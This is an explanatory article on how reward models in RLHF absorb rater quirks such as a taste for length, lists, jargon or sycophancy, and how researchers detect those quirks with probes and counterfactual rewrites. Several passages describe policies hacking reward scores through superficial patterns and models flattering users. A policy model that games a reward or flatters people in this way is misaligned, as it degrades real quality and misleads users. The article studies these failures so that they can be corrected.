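# Detecting reward models that internally track rater quirks rather than intended quality

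## Reward models and the difference between predicting raters and judging quality

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score. Companies that build language models train it on human judgments. A rater reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the one they prefer, and the network learns from many such choices to give the preferred response the higher score. Its scores then replace the raters' judgments while a language model trains on far more responses than people could read. The whole procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became the standard way to turn a raw language model into an assistant.

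Developers want the score to measure the intended quality, which means correctness, real helpfulness and whatever else they set out to reward, but they train the reward model to predict raters' choices. Those choices follow the intended quality much of the time, but they also have regularities of their own, called rater quirks, such as a taste for longer answers or a confident tone. A reward model that has absorbed a quirk will look accurate on any test of how well it predicts raters, but it will still push the language model towards the quirk. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured five high-quality reward models and found that biases involving length, overconfidence and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy) persist despite earlier work on all three.

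### From comparisons to a score

Reward models learn from preference pairs, each with a prompt, two responses, and a label showing which response the rater preferred. Public datasets contain tens of thousands of these pairs. HelpSteer3, which *RRC* (2026) used to train several reward models, has 40,500. Developers ask raters to compare responses rather than grade them because people often find comparing easier and do it more reliably.

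Something then has to turn choices into numbers. The usual tool is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a score r and sets the probability that a rater prefers response 1 to response 2 at

P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

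Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. For each pair, the loss that training tries to minimize is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). When the two rewards are equal, the loss is about 0.69, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. It falls to 0.31 if the chosen response's reward is higher by 1, and rises to 1.31 if it is lower by 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Logistic regression is a standard statistical method.

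The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the two responses in a pair. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score therefore leaves the loss unchanged. The constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. So a score of 4 on one question and 6 on another does not show that the second answer is better.

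The network itself is usually a converted language model. A language model turns text into a long vector of internal activations at each token (a word or piece of a word) and uses that vector to predict the next token. As Lambert describes the standard design, developers add a small linear layer, the reward head, which reads the vector at the last token of the response. That vector is the hidden state h, and the score is

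r = w·h + b,

where w holds one weight for each entry of h and b is a constant that cancels in every comparison. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, an open reward model that researchers often study, h has 4,096 entries. Whatever the network has computed about a response must reach the score through this one weighted sum. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for inspecting reward models, organises every tool around w for that reason. Some designs depart from the pattern. *OR Else* uses a small two-layer network as its head, and ArmoRM, another open model, combines 19 separate objectives with weights that depend on the prompt.

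### What the score is for

The language model that trains against the score is the policy. Left to maximise the score alone, it would drift into strange text that happens to score well, so developers add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the policy as it stood before this stage. The policy maximises

average score − β × KL(policy ‖ reference),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities over responses have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the price of moving. The best possible solution has a simple form, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use as the starting point of their analysis: the policy's probability of a response is proportional to the reference probability times e^(r/β).

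A one-point difference in score corresponds to a 73% preference among raters, but the exponential can make its effect on the policy much larger. If the reference model produces two responses equally often and their scores differ by one point, the optimal policy produces the higher-scoring one about seven times as often as the other when β is 0.5, and about 22,000 times as often when β is 0.1. A feature that adds a modest amount to the score can therefore dominate the policy's output. It also follows, as Lamparth and colleagues point out, that two reward models that rank every pair of responses identically can still produce different policies, because the policy depends on the size of the score differences as well as the ranking.

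In best-of-N, a simpler use of a reward model, the language model writes N responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, and the language model doesn't change unless the developer then trains it on the selected responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists OpenAI's WebGPT and Meta's Llama 2 Chat among the systems whose makers filtered responses this way. Researchers like best-of-N for testing because it puts real selection pressure on a score with little compute.

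Developers now use scalar reward models alongside other training signals. In mathematics and coding, they mostly check answers automatically, and for open-ended tasks many have turned to rubrics, lists of explicit criteria that a language model judges one by one (*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026). *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese language model of that name, describes a system for general conversation, writing and translation that combines fixed rules, learned scorers that it calls outcome reward models, and language models that act as judges. It reports that the learned scorers give a steadier signal than the judges and make training efficient, but that a policy can more easily exploit them through superficial patterns. Learned scorers appeal to developers largely because they need less compute. In one matched comparison in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based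 Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small trained scorer used 2.3 hours of judging time where a generative judge used 25, and the policy trained with the small scorer did better on a science benchmark, 0.643 to 0.594.

### The target is the rater's choice

A reward model's training loss depends on which response the rater preferred, not on the quality of the responses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines the training as fitting the reward model to human preferences while the true reward stays unobserved. Raters express those preferences under particular instructions and often in a hurry. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a labeler who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. If an AI judge replaces the human, the score picks up the AI judge's quirks instead.

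The preferred response often is the better one, but even then, more data need not lead the network to settle on quality as the explanation. Suppose that in every training pair, the rater prefers a correct 200-word answer to a wrong 100-word one. One scoring rule gives 2 points for being correct, and another gives 2 points per hundred words and ignores correctness. Both score the preferred answer 2 points higher, so both give it an 88% chance of being chosen and have the same loss. More pairs of the same kind would not change this. But if the correct answer has 100 words and the wrong one has 200, the first rule gives the correct answer an 88% chance of winning, while the second gives it 12%.

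The literature treats the difference between predicting raters and judging quality as a problem of identifiability. Lamparth and colleagues explain that, under the Bradley–Terry model, comparisons determine the true reward only up to a prompt-dependent shift, and only if the raters' choices express the true reward. Many reward functions can fit the same finite set of choices, and a feature unrelated to quality can look just like one that matters. Testing on held-out pairs won't reveal the problem if the same kind of raters labelled the same kind of responses.

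The problem is worse when raters really do prefer longer answers. We can extend the invented example with pairs in which the short answer is correct. If raters pick the long, wrong answer in 60% of these pairs, and still pick the long, correct answer in 88% of the original pairs, a score built from correctness and length can fit both figures exactly. It gives about 0.8 points for being correct and 1.2 points for each extra hundred words. This time the data distinguish between the candidates, and the one with the quirk fits better. Training that fits the raters' choices perfectly therefore produces a reward model that gives more weight to an extra hundred words than to correctness.

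Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), of the Alignment Research Center, gave a general form of this argument in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. One network predicts what the security camera will show. A second output, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there, and humans supply the training answers by watching the video. Two kinds of reporter fit those answers. The direct translator reports what the prediction network has inferred about the room, while the human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe. As long as the humans judge correctly, the two give the same answers and have the same loss. Their answers differ only when the video is misleading, for example because a thief has tampered with the camera. If the training data contains human mistakes, the simulator gets a lower loss because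 it reproduces them.

A reward model can likewise learn either to judge the quality of a response or to predict the rater's score. Christiano and colleagues mostly set human error aside, since their problem arises without it. Reward-model data normally contains rater errors and idiosyncratic tastes, so it is more natural to expect a model that predicts the rater. The reward-model case is easier to study because a researcher can usually write a short correct answer and a long wrong one and see which scores higher, whereas nobody in the diamond story can check the room.

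The gap between the score and the intended quality causes harm when a policy is optimised to raise the score. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) define reward hacking as training that shifts a policy towards outputs that raise the score but lower the true objective. The score and the true objective tend to rise together early in training. Strong optimisation then moves the policy towards kinds of response that were rare in the preference data, where the reward model had few examples to learn from.

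### Four claims about length

Suppose someone suspects that a reward model favours long answers. That suspicion can mean any of four things:

1. Correlation: longer responses tend to get higher scores.
2. Effect: making a response longer, with everything else held fixed, changes its score.
3. Decodability: a simple classifier can read the length of the response off the hidden state.
4. Use: the reward head draws on that information when it computes the score.

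Only effect and use establish that the reward model relies on length. The other two take less work to show, and it is easy to mistakenly report them as proof of that reliance.

Measuring the correlation between reward and length only requires scoring a large set of responses and counting their words. Lamparth and colleagues did this for five reward models on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, and found an average correlation of 0.316 in absolute value. This clear association could come from a reward model that rewards length itself, or from one that rewards completeness and not length, since complete answers tend to be longer. Training also constrains only the relative scores of responses to the same prompt, so a correlation pooled over many prompts mixes real preferences with meaningless score differences between prompts.

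To show that a feature affects a reward model's score, a researcher has to change that feature. The usual method is the counterfactual rewrite. To test length, for example, the researcher lengthens a response while keeping its content, then scores both versions. If the score moves consistently over many such pairs, length affects it, regardless of how the model works internally. It is difficult to change only the length, because padding also makes a text more repetitive and less direct. A later section covers how researchers handle this.

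Length is a spurious feature only if, with everything else held fixed, changing it changes the score but not the intended quality. Lamparth and colleagues formally define a feature as spurious if, given the prompt and the other listed features, the expected true reward does not depend on it. Examining the reward model alone cannot show whether a feature is spurious, because that depends on what the designers wanted.

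Testing decodability requires a probe, a simple classifier fitted to hidden states to predict some property of the text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high probe accuracy as correlational evidence that the information is present, which is weaker than evidence that the model uses it. Networks encode a good deal of information they do not need. In experiments on small synthetic tasks, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) recovered a property well above chance even when the property was random noise unrelated to the task. Inferring use from decodability is especially weak for length, because a network first trained to predict text token by token is likely to track position. A probe for length will therefore probably succeed on almost any reward model, biased or not.

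Even if a quantity affects a network's output and can be decoded from a hidden unit, the network may not use that unit to compute the output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The network takes three numbers, i, j and k. Its three hidden units hold i + j, i + j + k, and k, and their output weights are 0, 1 and 0. A probe can read k from the third unit without error, and changing k in the input changes the output. But k affects the output only through the second unit, so changing the third unit's value directly has no effect on the output.

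Let w be the output weights of a reward model, and let v be a unit vector in the space of hidden states along which length seems to vary. Moving the final hidden state a distance α along v changes the score by exactly α(w·v). If w·v is zero, this movement doesn't change the score, no matter how well a probe reads length from that direction. At earlier layers, a researcher has to alter the activations and run the rest of the network to measure the effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites an early test of this kind, which removed the information a probe had found and measured how behaviour changed. The probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the information affected behaviour.

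The arithmetic at the last layer is easy, but it doesn't show whether v represents only length. Nadaf extracted a verbosity direction from contrasting texts. In the Skywork model, this direction had a cosine of 0.32 with w, and each unit of movement along it raised the score by about 0.91. In ArmoRM, the corresponding figures were −0.05 and −0.003. The Skywork figures don't necessarily mean that the model rewards wordiness, because the directions for confidence and hedging, which are close to opposites, also had positive cosines with w, 0.26 and 0.25. The three directions probably share some component, perhaps the general polish of a response, which may account for much of the verbosity figure. When Nadaf compared longer and shorter versions of actual responses, Skywork gave the longer ones lower scores, though on only three pairs.

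A reward model can show one kind of reliance on length without the other, because the two tests measure different effects. Rewriting a response to change its length measures the total effect of length on the score. Intervening on the hidden state measures the effect through one route, which another part of the network may cancel. Rewrites are enough for choosing between two reward models, but removing length from the network also requires knowing the route, since deleting a direction that the reward head does not use leaves the score unchanged.

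## How quirks get into a reward model

A reward model can pick up a quirk from the raters whose choices it learns to predict, from the language model it was built on, or from the way its makers selected and edited the training pairs. The remedy depends on the source, because more careful raters won't remove a bias that the language model already had before preference training.

### Raters' choices

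*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models with people on five features: length, structure (lists in place of prose), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (touching on many aspects of a topic without saying anything specific about them). For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to strengthen the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The study compared the two rewrites with each other, so any side effect of rewriting should affect both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human preference.

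Four reward models scored the same pairs. All four had trained on the Skywork collection, about 80,000 preference pairs drawn from several public datasets. On average, the models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while the raters preferred it in 33.7%. The models favoured the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, and the raters in 20.9%. Across the five features, the models disagreed with the majority of raters on 39.4% of pairs, and for jargon and vagueness on more than half. On jargon, the models agreed with the raters no more often than chance would predict. Two judges who favour jargon at those rates and decide independently would disagree on 49% of pairs.

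The raters were not a very reliable standard, though. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Raters choosing at random would average 0.75, or a little less if they sometimes declared a tie. Actual agreement was 0.72 for length and 0.74 for sycophancy, and only structure (0.81) and vagueness (0.86) were well above chance. So for length, the overall rates of 60% and 34% are more informative than the pair-by-pair disagreement.

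A low disagreement rate doesn't rule out a quirk either, because it compares the reward models with the raters, not with intended quality. Structure had the lowest rate, 12.6%. The reward models favoured the list version in 89.5% of pairs, and the raters did so about as often. This preference could be good judgment, if lists make answers easier to use, or a rater quirk that the reward models have copied, if raters just like how lists look. The disagreement rate would not reveal such a quirk.

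To see where the preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues counted the features in 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one response in a pair had a list structure, raters preferred it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%, even though raters in the controlled comparison disliked it. A likely explanation is that jargon comes with expertise in ordinary responses, and raters reward the expertise. A reward model trained only on their choices would then learn to reward the jargon too.

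These imbalances are modest compared with an 89.5% preference, and Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models exaggerate what is in the data. Some of the exaggeration would occur even if a model fit the data exactly. Suppose a Bradley–Terry model's only input were which response in a pair had the list. It would fit the 65.5% by giving lists an extra 0.64 points, and if two responses differed only in structure, it would score the list higher every time. With β at 0.1, those 0.64 points make the optimal policy produce a list about 600 times as often as prose that is equally likely under the reference model.

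Small imbalances also matter because some features are much easier to learn than others. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets in which the rule "the longer response wins" predicts the label only 56%, 60% and 63% of the time. Yet among responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67. Throughout training, the models scored the two responses in most pairs almost equally. Where a model did become confident, it usually favored the longer response, and this was also true of its confident mistakes.

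Both of these studies began with features that the researchers already suspected. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead derived features from seven public datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. They converted the two responses in each pair into embeddings (vectors that represent the meaning of a text), subtracted one from the other, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This network re-expresses a vector as a few active features out of many, here about 4 out of 32. A language model then described each feature in words, and a regression estimated how much the feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, holding the difference in length fixed.

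Direct, on-topic answers and structured formatting tended to win in every dataset, but many other preferences varied with the raters and the platform. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots' answers, headings, lists and bold type raised the win rate by 19 percentage points, and refusing a request lowered it by 31. In HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered the win rate by 14 points, so a developer who mixes the two datasets is training on contradictory labels. Informal language helped on Reddit but hurt in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about contentious topics. Expressing uncertainty also lowered the win rate by 14 points in HH-RLHF, which is one way a reward model can learn to reward confidence.

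Movva and colleagues acknowledge that the regression can't show whether a feature caused the raters' choices, but a reward model can learn a feature even if it didn't. In Community Alignment, a dataset meant to cover diverse values, responses that stressed environmental sustainability lost 34 points, although 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions, so the raters were probably penalizing irrelevance. A reward model trained on their choices could learn to penalize sustainability itself, even in answers to questions about it.

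Averaging can also hide opposite preferences among raters. Community Alignment records who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how much weight each rater gave to each feature. Raters differed most, by far, over lists, and these differences varied somewhat with age, gender and education. Most raters preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. A reward model that gives each response a single score can't match both groups, so it applies the majority's taste to the other 18%. Fitting the weight on lists to each rater, using 16 of their conversations, improved a standard measure of predictive accuracy by 1.1%, a small but statistically significant gain.

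### The base model

A reward model starts as a language model, with the associations that model learned from its training text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked how much these associations persist in the reward model. They give the reward model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and have it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Earlier work by the same group had found a difference between two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. The one based on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one based on Meta's Llama to variants of "Freedom".

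To check whether this was more than an anecdote, they put 54 versions of the question to ten leading reward models. They used word lists from psychology to pick out answers about agency (success, skills, freedom) and communion (love, friends, family). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever, so the scores depend on the question's meaning and not just on how common a word is. The differences were medium-sized (Cohen's d of about 0.4). The underlying language models, including versions that had only been pretrained, showed the same split in the probabilities they assign to these words.

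Ten models from different developers differ in many ways besides the base, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, used identical data and settings, and saved a copy every 1,000 steps. With the Skywork pairs, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four saved copies, levelled off about a third of the way through training, and never closed. They then tried subsets of another dataset, from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. More data shrank the gap, and the two models converged at roughly 100,000 pairs. Reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after that many pairs. Two models trained by others showed a large gap even after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text and may have preserved its values too.

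Preference training doesn't remove the difference, probably because few of the training pairs are relevant to it. Movva and colleagues point out that a dataset can only measure a preference along dimensions where its paired responses differ. If the two responses in nearly every pair are equally warm or equally individualistic, a network can fit the labels without changing how it scores that trait, so it keeps the base model's leaning.

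Most of this evidence comes from one-word answers, and a disagreement over "love" and "freedom" may matter little for a page of tax advice. It is also unclear which model is biased, since the question has no right answer. But in the controlled runs, the same choices by the same raters produced different scores, so a reward model's quirk need not come from the raters. Developers could check for this by training two different base models on the same pairs. If a bias shows up in only one, the raters can't be the whole explanation. If it shows up in both, it may come from the raters or from something the base models share.

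### Curation that pushes the other way

Developers who know that raters favour long answers can edit the data to compensate, and the reward model then learns the edit. Singhal and colleagues tried a simple version, discarding pairs until, for any given difference in length, the longer response won as often as it lost. On WebGPT, a set of human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions, this moved the correlation between length and reward from 0.72 to −0.13. The new reward model therefore slightly favoured shorter answers, although the raters had slightly favoured longer ones.

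Balancing the training data by length lowered the reward model's accuracy at predicting the raters from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. Some loss was expected, since the test labels also favour long answers. But always picking the longer answer is right only 55.7% of the time, so the original model must have used something besides length. The balanced model seems to have lost part of that too, perhaps because it had fewer pairs to learn from. Balancing worked better on technical questions from Stack Exchange, where the resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the model it started from and beat the policy trained on the unbalanced score in 57% of comparisons. On a third dataset, with synthetic labels, the correlation between length and score fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

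Bharadwaj and colleagues used one of several ways to retrain a reward model against a known bias, which is to add training pairs that counter it. They took training pairs in which neither response showed a given feature, such as wordiness, vagueness or jargon, had GPT-4o write the feature into the rejected response, and kept the label. They then fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. Average disagreement with the raters fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often models and raters favoured a feature fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed. The table gives the change for each feature in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

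| Feature | How often the models favour it | Disagreement with raters |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The drop in disagreement is clearly more than noise only for vagueness and jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases for structure and sycophancy to overcorrection. Before fine-tuning, the reward models favoured lists about as often as the raters did and flattery less often, and the new pairs pushed both lower. This explanation fits the method, since the response with the feature is the rejected one in every added pair, so none of the pairs teaches the model when a list is the right choice. Still,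 the intervals are too wide to be sure that either increase is real. Moving away from the raters on sycophancy also may not be a mistake, because they picked the flattering version about half the time and designers may well want less flattery than that.

Curators can also overrule the raters. Chatbot Arena users tended to vote against refusals even when the other response was unsafe. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs that showed this pattern most strongly, then trained a reward model on the relabeled data. Its accuracy on a set of safety comparisons rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for random guessing, and its performance elsewhere did not measurably decline. Most developers would welcome that change, but the way the reward model scores refusals now reflects the curators' judgment rather than the voters'.

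Anyone who studies a published reward model may be seeing the effects of edits like these without knowing it. The Skywork collection already includes OffsetBias, a dataset designed to counter biases in automated evaluators. This could be why the Skywork model scored the longer versions lower in Nadaf's three-pair test, although the four Skywork-trained models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested scored longer responses higher on average.

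### How much of the length effect is legitimate

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues showed how much of the improvement from RLHF could come from length alone. They trained policies with PPO, then the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. When they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the total reward gain remained, or 15% in a run that stayed closer to the starting model. On the Stack Exchange questions, about half of the gain remained. They then replaced the reward model with a reward for approaching a target length. Judged by language models instead of humans, the resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the reward model.

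These were 7-billion-parameter models with weak reward models by today's standards, and the judges may themselves have preferred longer answers. But word count doesn't seem to fully explain the result. The policy trained with length as its only reward averaged 118 tokens per answer, while picking the longest of eight samples from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens but no improvement. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive filler, so the policy had to lengthen its answers by making them more descriptive.

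*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song et al., 2024) argues that LLM judges favor longer answers because they usually contain more information. It splits response quality into desirability, which includes correctness and consistency and doesn't depend on length, and information mass, the amount of information in the response, measured by conditional entropy. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred a single copy of an answer to the same answer pasted three times in a row more often than not, which suggests that it doesn't reward length itself. Asking for a detailed answer raised the win rate, and asking for a concise one lowered it. Human preferences followed the same pattern in a study with 25 raters from the tech industry, where detailed answers beat GPT-4's ordinary ones 61.6% of the time and concise answers won only 10.8%.

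Extra length eventually stopped raising the win rate. Against ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words, GPT-4's answers of 600 to 800 words won 71.2% of comparisons, and those of 800 to 1,000 words won 67.0%. Hu and colleagues attribute the decline to falling desirability. This part of the theory is weak because they vary desirability through prompts without measuring it separately, and it's hard to see what result would count against the split. Entropy also can't distinguish useful facts from useless ones.

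But the basic point doesn't depend on the formula. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, GPT-4o was told to lengthen the answer and change nothing else, and raters preferred the longer version only 33.7% of the time. The two studies used different questions and raters, so the comparison is rough, but people seem to like longer answers when the extra words tell them something, and to dislike padding. If so, part of the length effect in preference data is legitimate, and a reward model that ignored it would be discarding evidence about quality.

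It is less clear whether reward models make the same distinction. Hu and colleagues had ten of them score concise, ordinary and detailed answers, and all ten scored the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest. That ranking could reflect a preference for information or simply for length. They also found that chosen responses were generally longer than rejected ones across 14 preference datasets, which is ambiguous in the same way. The 60.1% that Bharadwaj and colleagues measured on their lengthened answers is better evidence, and it suggests that reward models give some credit for padding.

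Whether length counts as spurious also depends on which other features are listed, because the definition Lamparth and colleagues use holds those features fixed. If the list omits completeness, length will act as a proxy for it and count as relevant, but adding a good measure of completeness may show that the same length effect is spurious. Raters' choices alone can't fully separate length from completeness, so a developer who wants to stop rewarding padding but keep rewarding substance needs other evidence, such as responses rewritten to change only length or only completeness.

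## Testing for quirks by rewriting responses

Comparing the average scores of long and short responses can't establish whether a reward model favors longer responses, because the two groups may also differ in other ways, such as completeness. Suppose a reward model gives 3 points to complete answers and 1 point to incomplete ones, regardless of length. If 80% of the long responses are complete but only 30% of the short ones are, the long responses will average 2.6 points and the short ones 1.6, even though length has no effect on the score. Scoring more responses of the same kind will only measure that gap more precisely.

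Causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect, has a standard definition of the quantity we want. Write R(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. For each response, imagine two versions that are identical in everything except length, a long one, Y(1), and a short one, Y(0). The average treatment effect of length on the reward is

ATE = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))],

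where E is the average over prompts and responses. The gap between the two simple averages equals the average effect among the long responses plus an extra term, which is how far those responses would still outscore the short ones if someone cut them down to size. In the example the effect is 0 and the extra term is 1.

A dataset contains only one version of each response, so we can't compare a response with a version of it that differs in just one feature. Medical researchers have the same problem because they can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it, so they assign treatments at random. A language model can write the missing version of a response, called a counterfactual rewrite, but models asked to change one feature tend to change others too.

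### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, found a way to estimate the average effect with a rewriter that makes unwanted changes. For a long response, it works like this:

1. Tell a language model (they used GPT-4o) to make the response shorter and change nothing else.
2. Give it the result and tell it to make that longer, again changing nothing else.
3. Score both rewrites and subtract the short one's score from the long one's.

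The original response's score is not part of the estimate. For a response that starts out short, the order is reversed. The estimate is the average over all the responses.

Suppose a long response scores 2.0, a shortened rewrite of it scores 1.4, and a rewrite that lengthens the shortened version again scores 1.7. Comparing the original with the shortened version suggests that length adds 0.6 to the score. But the lengthened rewrite scores 0.3 less than the original, so the rewriter must have changed something besides length, perhaps by dropping a friendly opening. If both rewrites lack that opening, the difference between them, 1.7 − 1.4 = 0.3, is a better estimate of the effect of length.

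The correction can be large in practice. *RATE* includes eight randomly chosen examples of length rewrites from ELI5, a collection of explanations from Reddit, with ArmoRM scores mostly between 0.08 and 0.17. The longer version scores higher in all eight comparisons between an original and its first rewrite, by 0.019 on average. When the two rewrites are compared instead, the longer version scores higher in five of the eight, by an average of 0.002. All four answers that were originally short scored higher after being lengthened and shortened again. One of them was a rambling, uncapitalised answer about early shooting games, which GPT-4o tidied up as it rewrote it. Eight examples can't settle how ArmoRM treats length, but they show how easily the effect of tidying a text can be mistaken for the effect of lengthening it.

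Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. Call the target feature W, the features that the rewriter never touches Z (such as the topic), and the features that it may change by accident ξ (such as typos). The unwanted changes to ξ must follow the same distribution whichever way the rewriter is changing W. The reward must also split into a sum,

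R = R₁(x, W, Z) + R₂(x, ξ),

so that the unwanted changes are worth the same in a long response as in a short one. When we subtract one rewrite's score from the other's, the two R₂ terms have the same expected value and cancel, which leaves the effect of W. Reber and colleagues offer these as sufficient conditions, to show that imperfect rewrites can work at all.

To test the method, the researchers needed cases where they knew the answer. They took IMDB film reviews, added typos only to those that began with a vowel, and estimated how much beginning with a vowel affected the score from FsfairX, an open reward model. The true effect should be close to zero. However, GPT-4o corrects typos even when told to change nothing else. One review with typos in 30% of its words scored −7.6. Its rewrite, which began with a consonant and had no typos, scored −5.6, and so did the rewrite of the rewrite.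 Comparing the original with the first rewrite would therefore give an effect of −2 points for an opening vowel, while comparing the two rewrites gives zero. Across the dataset, the single-rewrite estimate and the simple comparison of averages both became more negative as the typos increased, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

In another test, Reber and colleagues replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, because its output should not depend on length. They resampled the reviews so that the share of positive ones that were long rose in steps from 50% to 100%. The simple comparison's estimate changed with the imbalance. Both rewriting methods' estimates stayed near zero, though the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards. They also measured how helpfulness affects ArmoRM's score, an effect that should be positive, while making helpful answers in the data increasingly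 complex. The simple comparison's estimate rose, and those from both rewriting methods stayed roughly constant. The second rewrite seems to matter most when the rewriter's habits happen to match a flaw in the data, as they did with the typos. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

On three leading reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects than *RATE*'s double-rewrite estimate for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. OffsetBias introduced one of these models to correct biases in FsfairX, including length bias. By the double-rewrite estimate, the new model reduced length bias less than the simple comparison suggested, and it may have started to penalise complexity. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias in reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation.

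The double-rewrite results are probably better evidence that correlations exaggerate length bias than that the bias doesn't exist. Bharadwaj and colleagues also compared two rewrites with each other, and their reward models still favoured the longer one far more often than people did. Fein and colleagues found a length bias too.

### Where the correction fails

The assumption about unwanted changes is hardest to defend when the feature being tested is length. A rewriter often adds information when it lengthens an answer and removes it when it shortens one. Because these changes depend on the direction of the rewrite, they don't cancel, and the estimate mixes the value of the extra information with the value of the extra words. A researcher who wants to measure only the effect of padding has to instruct the rewriter to add only padding. Reber and colleagues accept that changing the instruction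 changes the feature being measured.

One of Reber and colleagues' examples shows how double rewriting can give a misleading estimate of the effect of sentiment. The original response listed what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" provide, and the negative rewrite changed this to "unable to". ArmoRM's score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when GPT-4o made the response positive again. The method attributes the 0.07 difference between the two rewrites to sentiment, but the negative version also contradicts the original's claims, so the reward model may have been penalising a false statement. Reber and colleagues suggest checking whether the second rewrite restores the original scores, and here it did, almost exactly. That check can detect changes that persist through both rewrites, such as corrected typos, but not changes that the second rewrite undoes.

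Some responses have no sensible opposite. When GPT-4o had to add sentiment to a neutral question about folding clothes, it asked whether the user wanted them "annoyingly the same size".

The assumption that the reward splits into a sum can also fail. Both versions that *RATE* compares are in GPT-4o's tidy prose, so if a reward model gives a larger bonus for length when the writing is rough, the estimate won't reflect that. As Reber and colleagues point out, even a correct estimate describes only the reward model, not how a policy trained on the score will behave.

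### A zero average can hide opposite effects

Suppose lists add a point to a reward model's score for how-to guides and subtract a point from its score for replies to grieving users. If a test set has equal numbers of both, the average treatment effect of lists is zero, even though lists change the score of every response.

The stricter property is counterfactual invariance. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, take the definition from earlier work by Veitch and colleagues. Let T(z) be the prompt and response as they would have been if a feature had the value z. A reward model r is counterfactually invariant to the feature if

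r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all z and z′.

This has to hold for each prompt and response separately. An invariant reward model therefore has zero average effect on any set of prompts, but a reward model with zero average effect on one set isn't necessarily invariant.

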